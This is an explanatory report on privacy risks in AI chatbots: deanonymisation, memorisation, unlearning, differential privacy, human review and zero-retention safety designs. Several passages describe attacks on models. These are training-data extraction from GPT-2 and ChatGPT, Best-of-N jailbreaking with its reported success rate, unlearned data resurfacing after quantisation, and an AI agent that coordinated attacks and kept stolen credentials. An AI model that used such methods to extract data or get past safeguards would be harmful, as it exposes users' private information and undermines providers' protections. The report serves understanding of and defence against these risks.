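Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people about their work, with some identifying details removed. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to try to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research in these interviews. The model named nine correctly and two wrongly, and refused or gave up on the rest. The team had no list of the scientists' true names, so they judged the matches by hand. Their searches on online profiles cost between $1 and $4 each.

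Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by inventing interviews with real people. They wrote 822 interviews using public facts about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, but left out who those people were. The five best set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Answers that the six strongest set-ups with web search marked as high confidence were right about nine times in ten or more, so an attacker could discard the doubtful matches and keep a shorter, mostly correct list.

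Wen and Li, however, could verify only 43 matches (3.4 per cent) among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews. People who answer strangers' questions on Reddit and have their own websites are unusually easy to find. The lower figure is probably closer to the risk for an ordinary office worker, although it leaves out any correct matches the researchers couldn't verify.

The standard precaution is software that masks the names of people, places and organisations. Wen and Li tried this on a sample of interviews that the models could already identify, and at least one model still named the person in 85.3 per cent of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving average accuracy, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors. Given these results, OpenAI's heavy redaction of the 20 million court-ordered conversations looks less excessive.

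### The provider's own records

A provider doesn't need the open web to identify someone, because it already holds other chats under that person's account. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested how much those chats help. They took more than 175,000 real conversations, hid who wrote the most recent quarter, and had software match each of these to the most similar older conversation. They allowed the software to wrongly match 10 per cent of the users who had no older conversations on file.

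At that error rate, the software linked at least one chat to the right person for 50 to 75 per cent of people using coding tools. There were only about 30 of these users, and programmers probably return to the same projects, which makes their chats easier to match. For users of a general chatbot, the figure was at most about 10 per cent. If a provider knew half the people in a group of general chatbot users, it would wrongly match about as many strangers as the known users it correctly identified. That is far better than picking a name at random from several hundred, but poor evidence against any particular person. Tools that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference.

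These results bear on whether a chat legally counts as anonymous or as personal data. A chat with the name removed might be anonymous for an outside contractor who sees nothing else, but still be personal data for the provider that stores its author's other chats. The EDPB also cautions companies against arguing that they have no motive to identify anyone, since motives are hard to prove and can change.

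### Guessing traits from what remains

An advertiser may not need someone's name if it can guess their age, sex and country. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that software flagged as containing a self-description, such as "as a single mother", then asked a language model to guess who had written the rest.

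On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. For country and gender, it needed only about the first 5 per cent of a history. The country score may be inflated because place names may have stayed in the text. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, but its methods section indicates that this step was for a separate audit.

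The model's errors followed stereotypes. It associated technical questions with men and fluent English with Americans, so it classified half the women as men and assigned about half the Pakistanis to the wrong country. It correctly identified nobody aged 45 or over. Users who fit the stereotypes lose some privacy, while those who don't may see advertisements meant for someone else, or suffer more serious harm if a lender or employer relies on the guess.

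Subtler traits seem harder to infer. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) compared models' judgements with personality questionnaires from 555 interviews and found that the models' ability was limited.

### When a model repeats its training text

Each adjustment during training makes the model slightly more likely to predict the correct next fragment of a passage. The model learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning from millions of passages. A telephone number can't be predicted from a general rule, but if the same number appears often enough in the training text, the adjustments can add up until the model reproduces it. Researchers call this *memorisation*.

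By a common definition, a model has memorised a string if it reproduces the string exactly when given the text that came before it in the training data. The model must always pick the most likely next fragment during this test. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) adapts this definition to bots that take bookings. The bot gets only part of its record of what a customer wants (such as an expensive Chinese restaurant on the north side of town) and has to complete the record without seeing the conversation.

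Another method is to plant a *canary*, a made-up secret that researchers add to the training data and later look for in the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a score for this in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). If the canary is a six-digit code, the researchers rank all million possible codes from most to least probable according to the model, and the score is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank). A planted code that ranks first scores about 20, the maximum. One that ranks 500,000th scores 1, which is about what would be expected for a code that wasn't in the training data.

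Canaries don't behave quite like real data. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that a model can memorise canaries much more strongly when more of them are added, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about any single real record. The paper also finds that a canary seen a few times near the end of training can leave a stronger trace than one seen far more often earlier.

The first well-known extraction from a large language model came in 2021, when Carlini and another group of colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One passage contained a real person's name, address and telephone number. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 to recover more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT, even though OpenAI had trained it to act as an assistant rather than continue text. Both groups mostly recovered material from the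 public web.

How much a model leaks depends largely on its size and on how often the data was repeated in training. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers added canaries (planted test strings) to a model's training data one, four or 16 times. Most kinds leaked noticeably only at 16 repetitions, but secrets made of rare fragments leaked to some extent even at one or four. Larger models can store more detail and leak more of it. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that birthdays, email addresses and home addresses are especially prone to leak.

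A trained model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a single chat about a biopsy word for word. It is more likely to reproduce a user's address and telephone number if she pastes the same signature block into 200 letters, unless the provider removes the details or the duplicates before training.

### What is known about models trained on chats

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of its users' conversations a hosted chatbot repeats. An outsider would need the provider's training set to confirm that a chatbot's output matched a user's conversation, and providers don't release their training sets.

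The closest evidence comes from OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of its training data. The last stages of the model's training included 939,000 sample exchanges, about 100,000 of them from WildChat, the collection of volunteers' ChatGPT conversations. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had the model generate text freely and searched the training set for the closest match to each output.

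Exact or nearly exact copies were rare, but the researchers found at least ten times as much memorised material when they compared meaning instead of wording. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice maths problem and its answer but changed some of the wrong options.

How much a near-copy matters depends on the secret. A telephone number with two wrong digits is useless to a stranger, but a paraphrase of the Aldermere chat would identify the vet as easily as the original. Exact-match tests could therefore make a model trained on personal stories look safer than it is. However, the researchers' method requires control over the model's input that closed chatbots don't normally give their users, so the result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

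The method of training also matters. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and software adjusts it towards those that score well, so the model doesn't have to predict a user's words one by one. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) found that this kind of training did not make a model more likely to reproduce canaries hidden in documents it had read, but Barbero and colleagues report that models do repeat the questions used in reinforcement learning. The two experiments looked for different things. A provider could use chats as documents or as questions, or write new practice questions based on them.

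### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the model

Software can erase a stored chat because it has a location on a disk. After a model has been trained on that chat, there is no single place in the model from which to erase it. Training on the chat changed a vast number of the model's internal numbers by tiny amounts, and every later adjustment started from those changed numbers. To remove the chat's influence, the provider would have to work out what all the later adjustments would have been without it.

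Further training doesn't reliably stop a model from leaking sensitive data either. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tested older Meta models and found that training them on new tasks had no consistent effect on leaks and sometimes increased them.

*Exact unlearning* means producing the model that the provider would have got if it had never used the data. Because training involves chance, the formal requirement is that each possible model is as likely to result from unlearning as from training from scratch without the data. The obvious method is to retrain from scratch, which takes months and is very expensive for a leading model.

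Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete a record in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Removing one person's record then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. But each model learns from far less data, which can make the answers worse, and the advantage disappears if many people request deletion. A hundred requests spread at random would probably affect all 20 parts, and OpenAI was receiving roughly 2,000 deletion requests a day in 2024.

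*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the finished model until it seems not to have been trained on the material, for example by training it to predict the unwanted text badly and everything else as well as before. This takes a small fraction of the computing needed for retraining but doesn't guarantee that the material is gone. Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested it in *TOFU* (2024) using facts about 200 invented writers, which a model could have learned only from the researchers' own training data. None of the standard methods tested brought the model close to one that had never been trained on those facts.

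Material that a model seems to have forgotten can also come back. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning methods that try to remove specific knowledge while keeping the rest of the model useful. After unlearning, the models still held an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. This rose to 83 per cent when the researchers rounded the models' numbers more coarsely, a routine way to save memory. Unlearning had changed the numbers so little that rounding largely cancelled the changes.

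A provider can also add a filter that blocks a particular name or address. That may be all the person needs, but the filter doesn't change the model itself.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person in the first place. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

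Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

With ε = 1, the factor is e, about 2.7. Suppose S contains every outcome in which the finished model links the Aldermere vet with lymphoma, and training without her chats would produce such a model once in 1,000 attempts. Training with them would then produce one at most about 2.7 times in 1,000, plus δ, which developers usually set far below one in a million. With ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee is very weak, although models trained at this setting may still resist known attacks.

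The guarantee doesn't cover what a model could have learned from everyone else. If many chats show that vets worry about telling their partners bad news, the model may infer that a particular vet does too. The EDPB makes the same distinction when it suggests comparing how well an inference works with and without one person's record. If it works equally well both ways, it didn't come from that person's data.

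A promise of ε = 1 also means little unless the company says what counts as one person's data. If the guarantee covers a single chat and she has written ten, the permitted factor for all ten together can reach e^10, about 22,000. A user-level guarantee applies the ε = 1 limit to everything she wrote.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the model's parameters and adding random noise to each update. The noise makes the model less accurate and means training needs more computing power. Google's VaultGemma, a small 2025 model trained this way from scratch, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation in it. Its privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2, applied to individual passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not to all the text from one person.

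VaultGemma wasn't trained on chats, but researchers have applied differential privacy to chats in other projects. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Da Yu and colleagues at Google used it to train a model on requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The model then wrote artificial requests for training other models. Differential privacy matters here because a model trained on private text can pass some of it on in the artificial requests it writes. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to detect this. In *Urania* (2025), another Google team applied differential privacy to summaries of what people use chatbots for. These research projects used published collections of chats. The main chatbot providers don't appear to promise differential privacy when they train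 on consumers' conversations.

### Is memorisation the wrong thing to worry about?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that researchers have focused on memorisation when other harms are more pressing. They point to misleading consent screens, security breaches at providers, court orders, AI agents that pass on private data, and models that infer or look up facts about people. In support, they had a language model sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and checked samples of its work by hand.

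| Subject | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training data that leaks from a model | 48.4% |
| Chats exposed through a provider, or by uninformed consent | 43.6% |
| Traits inferred from text or images | 5.8% |
| Leaks through agents and connected data | 2.0% |
| Facts about a person gathered from public sources | 0.2% |

The paper's figure of 92 per cent for the share of research on the dominant topics is the sum of the first two rows, but the second row covers the provider-side exposure that Mireshghallah and Li want people to take seriously. They answer that most papers in that row propose ways to avoid collecting data centrally, such as computing on encrypted text, and that these do little for people who use today's chatbots. That is a fair criticism of the solutions, but it doesn't show that researchers ignored the problem. The count also starts in 2016, years before most of the newer risks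 existed, and leaves out law journals and conferences on how people use computers.

The best reply to their argument is that memorisation deserves extra attention because it is so hard to undo. A provider can quickly secure a leaky database, but it can't withdraw a chat from a model that millions already use. Mireshghallah and Li accept that fine-tuning, the later training that often includes users' data, carries a real risk of memorisation. They are less concerned about text that appears fewer than four times in the first, largest stage of training, but the rare-fragment canaries in *Train Once, Answer All* leaked to some extent even when they appeared that rarely.

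Their argument holds up well as advice to users, because courts have obtained far more ChatGPT conversations than anyone is known to have extracted from a model. It is weaker as a claim about wasted research, because no one has yet published the experiment that would matter most to users, on a hosted chatbot trained on their own chats.

### When the model itself is personal data

If a model contains personal data, European users' data protection rights could apply to the model as well as to the stored chats. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it keeps mathematical relations between fragments of words rather than the texts themselves.

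The board took a more cautious view that December. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it accepted that training turns text into numbers, but said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in those numbers if someone can get it out again. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in that data:

- that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model;
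- that someone could obtain it by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. They may demand more testing for a model open to the public than for one that only a company's employees can use. A model built to supply information about people in its training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous.

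If a company trained a model unlawfully but can show that the result is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model and that the earlier breach shouldn't affect its later use. This gives companies a strong reason to claim anonymity. Regulators should accept the claim only with sufficient evidence, which may include how the company filtered the training data and how well the model withstood attempts to extract that data. For a chatbot trained on its users' conversations, the company would have to give the regulator the kind of measurements that no provider appears to have published.

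## Who at the provider can read conversations

Software at the provider checks nearly every conversation on a hosted chatbot, whether or not the provider trains on it, but people read far fewer. Some employees and contractors read chats that the software has flagged as dangerous or against the rules. Others read samples of ordinary chats and rate the answers so that the company can improve the model. Turning off training may keep a chat away from the raters, but the software can still check it, and people can still read it if it is flagged.

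### Automated scanning

Most of the filters are classifiers, models that score a message on, for example, how likely it is to be a request for help with a weapon. If the score passes a threshold, the provider's software can block the reply, warn the user, put the chat in a queue for a person or change which model answers. In October 2025, OpenAI said it was changing where it sent parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress. It had been sending them to models that reason before they reply, and was switching to GPT-5 Instant so that users who had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would get help faster. The woman with the biopsy report could trigger that change of model by writing that she can't go on, without anyone at the company learning of it.

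Because real threats are rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless chats. Suppose, for illustration, that one chat in a million describes a genuine plan to hurt someone, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of these while wrongly flagging one harmless chat in 10,000. Out of a billion chats, it would flag 990 genuine plans and about 100,000 harmless chats from people such as crime novelists, angry ex-husbands and people describing a film. About 99 per cent of the chats human reviewers read would come from people who had no plan to hurt anyone.

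### Which chats people read

The providers' policies and help pages give these rules for human readers.

| Provider | Chats flagged for safety | Samples read to improve the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Authorised staff and contractors | Authorised staff and contractors, unless the user has opted out of training |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Designated members of the safety team | Chats that users submit as feedback |
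| Google (Gemini) | Human reviewers, even for temporary chats | Reviewers at outside companies, after Google disconnects the chat from the account |
| Microsoft (models on Azure, its business cloud) | An AI reviewer, then a person if necessary | None without the customer's permission |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Human or automated review | Human or automated review |
| xAI (Grok) | A limited number of authorised staff | A limited number of authorised staff |

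Among the consumer services, Anthropic has the narrowest rule. Its staff can't open a chat by default, and the main exceptions are for feedback and enforcing the usage policy. Meta has the loosest rule, because its terms allow human review of conversations that haven't been flagged, and users have no setting to opt out. Azure customers can apply for an exemption from human review, an option no consumer plan offers.

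In August 2025, contractors who rated Meta AI's conversations told Business Insider that they regularly saw real names, phone numbers, email addresses and selfies. They found the work through outside firms, including a platform owned by Scale AI. Meta said that it limits the personal information contractors see and has strict rules for handling it.

Meta's terms had disclosed human review, so the company probably didn't break a promise. But hiding the account name from a rater does little to protect a user who has put her name and photograph in the chat. In some of these conversations, users were treating the chatbot as a therapist or a romantic partner, and they are unlikely to have expected a freelancer to score its replies.

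### Studying usage without opening chats

Companies can also learn a good deal about what people use their chatbots for without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title such as "help with job applications". Clio then drops groups that come from too few users and runs a last check for private details. The analyst sees the groups and their sizes, but not the chats.

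OpenAI took a similar approach in a 2025 study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers labelled the messages, and the researchers never saw the text. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people, more than any team of reviewers could follow up.

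Tools like Clio reduce how much employees read, but software still has to process every conversation in the sample, and the protection depends partly on a model following instructions. Differential privacy, which Google's Urania project applied to the same task, gives a mathematical guarantee instead. Anthropic also uses Clio for safety work, where authorised staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations back to its accounts. They once found a network of accounts writing search-engine spam, although the individual chats didn't necessarily break any rule.

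### When a provider contacts the police

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect someone who seems to be planning to harm other people, a small trained team reads the conversation and can ban the account. If the team sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was not reporting self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

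This threshold drew criticism after February 2026, when a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account the previous June over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't report it, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI later loosened its criteria and said it would have reported the account under the new ones.

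In hindsight the case for calling the police looks overwhelming, but at the time the employees must also have been reviewing many other people's writing about guns, nearly all of it from people who would never shoot anyone. Lowering the threshold for reporting means giving the police more of that writing, along with the writers' names. No large provider appears to publish how many users it reports for threats on its own initiative, or how many of those reports prove justified, so outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is now about right.

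Providers have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. American law requires a provider that learns of such material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for it, but OpenAI does scan for it and made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, the company released another detection tool and support for police investigators in November 2026.

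### What zero data retention leaves out

Banks, hospitals and law firms ask for zero data retention (ZDR) because reviewers can't read a conversation that the provider no longer has. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) repeats the basic promise to keep no prompts or replies after processing, but the exceptions take much longer to explain. The table draws on OpenAI's technical documentation and Anthropic's help pages.

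| What can remain under ZDR | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Cached data | Encrypted intermediate results, for up to 24 hours | Scrambled, non-text versions of prompts, for a set time; templates for structured answers, for up to 24 hours |
| Features that need storage | Saved conversations, agents, batch jobs, fine-tuning and others | Batch jobs; beta products and the Claude for Work chat app are outside ZDR unless the contract includes them |
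| Safety records | Images flagged as possible child abuse material, for manual review | Classifier results; text from flagged sessions |
| Data sent to outside services | Whatever those services keep | Whatever those services keep |

Some of OpenAI's exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR) are brief. It keeps spoken replies for an hour so that a conversation can continue, and it keeps replies for about ten minutes when a customer has asked it to prepare them in the background. Other data stays until someone deletes it. For example, if a law firm uploads a client's contract as a stored file, OpenAI keeps a copy even if the firm's ZDR agreement covers its prompts.

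The companies differ most on the records they keep for safety reasons. If a Claude Code session breaks the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's ordinary ZDR terms have no comparable exception for text. Its exception for images could still matter to a hospital, because a classifier might wrongly flag a clinical photograph of a child as abuse material and send it to a human reviewer.

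Organisations can also lose the protection of zero data retention (ZDR) by accident. Anthropic's ZDR doesn't cover a developer who signs in to Claude Code with a personal account. On Azure, according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, ZDR affects only the platform's storage. It doesn't apply to prompts logged by a company's own software.

### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

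On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the most capable models it had offered. These "Mythos-class" models share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to the public. Anthropic required customers to let their prompts and replies be stored for 30 days, even if they had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The rule applied on every cloud service that offered the models, but on Amazon's and Google's services, the text stayed in the cloud company's environment.

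Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the company stores conversations with these models because some attacks become visible only when software compares many requests. According to the article, employees can open a stored conversation only if Anthropic's systems flag it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a log they can't alter records each access.

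Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, with exceptions that differ between versions of its article. One version lists legal duties and data that is part of a safety investigation. Another has a broader exception for anything Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. A filter can flag a prompt that nobody ever investigates, so the wording could determine whether Anthropic deletes a wrongly flagged prompt after 30 days.

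The change affected regulated businesses but not consumers, because Anthropic already kept consumers' chats. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

That claim overstates the law. The GDPR protects personal data, not trade secrets, and lets a processor store personal data on a customer's behalf under a suitable contract. The practical objections are more convincing. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies have to notify their own customers and amend contracts when they let an additional firm hold their data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports or information that could affect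 a share price, and those rules may exclude an Anthropic reviewer, however careful.

OpenAI made use of the complaint on 19 August by previewing Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to look for patterns of misuse while still offering zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a wider rollout and a technical white paper in September.

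Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, 12 weeks after the 30-day rule took effect. It had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this interim option to customers' internal business applications, with separate terms for some products built on Claude. Anthropic may withdraw the option.

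Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that the Anthropic system had entered public beta. The 30-day rule remains the default, and Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 when it released that model on 9 November. CX Today's headline therefore overstates the retreat. The Stack described the September change more accurately. Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts.

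By 23 November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the promised system, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, as an option. The documentation included instructions for qualifying and a reference to the white paper. It doesn't give the paper's publication date, so it's unclear whether OpenAI met its September target.

### How the two designs work

Suppose a bank uses Claude Fable 5.2 under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all the privacy options on, and someone steals an employee's login. Over a week, the thief asks Claude to list a company's servers, then write a script that tests passwords, then compress a large folder.

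Claude's ordinary filters check each request as it arrives and find nothing to block. The service then transfers the prompts and replies to storage in the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's key. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

Next, an automated scanner processes a rolling window of the stored traffic, so it can analyse the three requests together. If it detects an attack, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither prompts nor replies. The bank's security team collects the alert, opens the stored text and works out who was using the account, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

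OpenAI's version works in much the same way, but the provider receives more of the result. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns the activity's category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to restrict the account, without seeing the text. A customer who disagrees with the decision can check its own records and choose whether to share them in an appeal.

| | Private Safety Processing, with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
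|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses that option |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What the scanner reads | Related prompts and replies, considered together | A rolling window of prompts and replies |
| Who runs the scanner | OpenAI | Anthropic; Amazon on its Bedrock service and Google on its own |
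| What signal leaves the scanner | A full alert to the customer; category and severity to OpenAI | A Safety Case to the customer, without the text |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on any penalty | The customer's staff |

The "if" in Anthropic's column refers to three separate options, each of which a customer has to turn on: customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. If a company moved its logs to its own cloud account but left out automated review, Anthropic's staff may still be able to read them. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. The customer also has to find people to answer the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

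OpenAI's documentation describes two more arrangements that involve keeping text. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and nobody there reads it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from named customers for particular models and move them to one of these arrangements. It can move them to Safety Retention only if it finds this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In August OpenAI had presented Private Safety Processing as a way to "continue to offer ZDR", but customers who chose ZDR for its predictability have less predictability than they may think.

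### What a customer-held key prevents

A provider's software can usually still read stored conversations when the customer holds the encryption key. With OpenAI's existing key service for businesses, the customer creates a master key in its own cloud account, and the key never enters OpenAI's systems. The customer then gives OpenAI a role that lets its software have the cloud account encrypt and decrypt data. OpenAI's software can therefore read the stored text as long as the customer leaves that permission in place.

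This does protect the text from employees who lack the right permissions, and it lets the customer cut off the provider's access. But OpenAI warns that stored data becomes permanently inaccessible without the customer's key.

The key doesn't protect the text from the scanner, which has to read it. The customer is trusting the provider that the scanner sends out only a short alert. A later update could change what it sends, and the customer might not notice. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the difficulties of such designs. A key alone doesn't let customers check which program is running, but hardware attestation could.

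### Does the provider need to keep the text?

In support of the June rule, Anthropic argued that serious misuse shows up only across many requests, so the provider must store the text to find it.

Some serious misuse is hard to recognise from a single request. Pogorelec describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, in an operation against roughly 50 organisations. A filter that checked only one of those tasks could easily have classified it as routine computer work. But a single request for instructions to make a nerve agent is serious too, and a filter can catch it without any history. Anthropic itself claims only that "some attacks" require checking a longer history.

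It's less clear how much of this misuse came from customers with ZDR, who are organisations that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a figure. Its best argument that these customers still pose a risk is that attackers steal business credentials and then work from inside an approved account. But Anthropic was willing to give eligible customers ordinary ZDR on the Fable models for months while it built the new system, so it evidently thought the risk from them was tolerable for a while.

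CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. That information could be much less than the full text of users' conversations.

Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many slightly altered copies of a forbidden request, with scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one gets through. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" (2024) reports that the method broke through GPT-4o's safeguards on 89 per cent of test requests, with up to 10,000 attempts for each. A provider could detect this by counting near-identical or refused requests from an account, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR).

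Counting doesn't work for the thief at the bank, whose requests all look harmless. The provider would learn nothing from a list of low risk scores, so the scanner needs the text or a detailed summary of it. A security team can also use stored text to search for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack method and to check whether an alert was a mistake. None of this explains why the text should be kept for 30 days. Anthropic refers to "a meaningful period of time", and its announcement of the new system doesn't give the length of the scanner's window either. An attacker who knew the length could wait until the window had passed.

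Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are both based on the view that somebody has to store the text, but that it doesn't have to be the provider. Anthropic had concluded that it did, but reversed that position when it announced a system in which the customer could store the text instead.

Moving the text makes it harder for the provider to confirm an alert, and the customer could delete the evidence. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot if each company's text stays in separate storage. Both providers describe detection across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement whether the scanners can compare one customer's stored text with another's.

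Sending the alert to the customer also assumes that the customer is innocent, as a bank is when a thief or rogue employee uses its account. If the customer is a front company set up to attack others, the alert warns the attacker. OpenAI's design handles this better, because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it. Anthropic has its ordinary filters and enforcement systems for such cases, but its announcement doesn't make clear how much it learns from a Safety Case. But OpenAI can penalise a customer over text that no OpenAI employee has seen, and the customer may have to hand over some of that text to show that it did nothing wrong.

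### Is storage by the customer still zero retention?

The new designs still count as zero data retention (ZDR) by OpenAI's definition, because the promise concerns what OpenAI keeps. CX Today quotes Anthropic as offering "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which is harder to defend. Under the older kind of ZDR, nothing remained for anyone to demand or steal if the customer kept no logs of its own, whereas now a full record exists for as long as the scanner needs it. Gogia thinks ZDR has shifted the burden of keeping and examining evidence to the customer rather than removing it.

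The change may be small for the many large companies that already log their employees' prompts. For a law firm that had deliberately kept no record, it creates an archive of confidential work that an opponent in a lawsuit could request. If an employee asked the company chatbot about a miscarriage, her employer may also now have a copy of the conversation, and a reason to read it if the scanner raises an alert.

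The preservation order in the New York Times case left out ZDR traffic, but the new designs involve stored text, and no court seems to have decided whether that text is within the provider's "possession, custody, or control". A provider whose scanner has standing permission to read a customer's storage doesn't possess the text in the ordinary sense, but a determined opponent might argue that the provider has some control over it. The answer would probably depend on the provider's contract with the customer and how narrowly it limits the scanner.

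Individuals don't get these choices. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and that the new system doesn't cover them either. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports the same limit. Anthropic's system is also for organisations. A solicitor who works alone and pays for Claude Max can't choose where Anthropic stores her clients' confidential information or hold the encryption key. If a filter flags one of her chats, an Anthropic employee may read it, whereas a bank with the new safeguards can have its own staff review flagged chats.

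## Accounts, passwords and keys

A thief who logs in to a solicitor's account can read every chat she has saved, whereas an Anthropic employee normally needs a safety flag or user feedback before opening her chats.

### What one login opens

A chatbot account becomes more revealing as its owner uses it. One login gives access to every saved conversation, the memories drawn from them and any uploaded files, and often to a connected mailbox or cloud drive. People also give chatbots more background about themselves than they put in most emails, because it gets them better answers. A thief can find sensitive details without reading everything, by searching for a word such as "diagnosis" or asking the chatbot to summarise what it remembers about the user.

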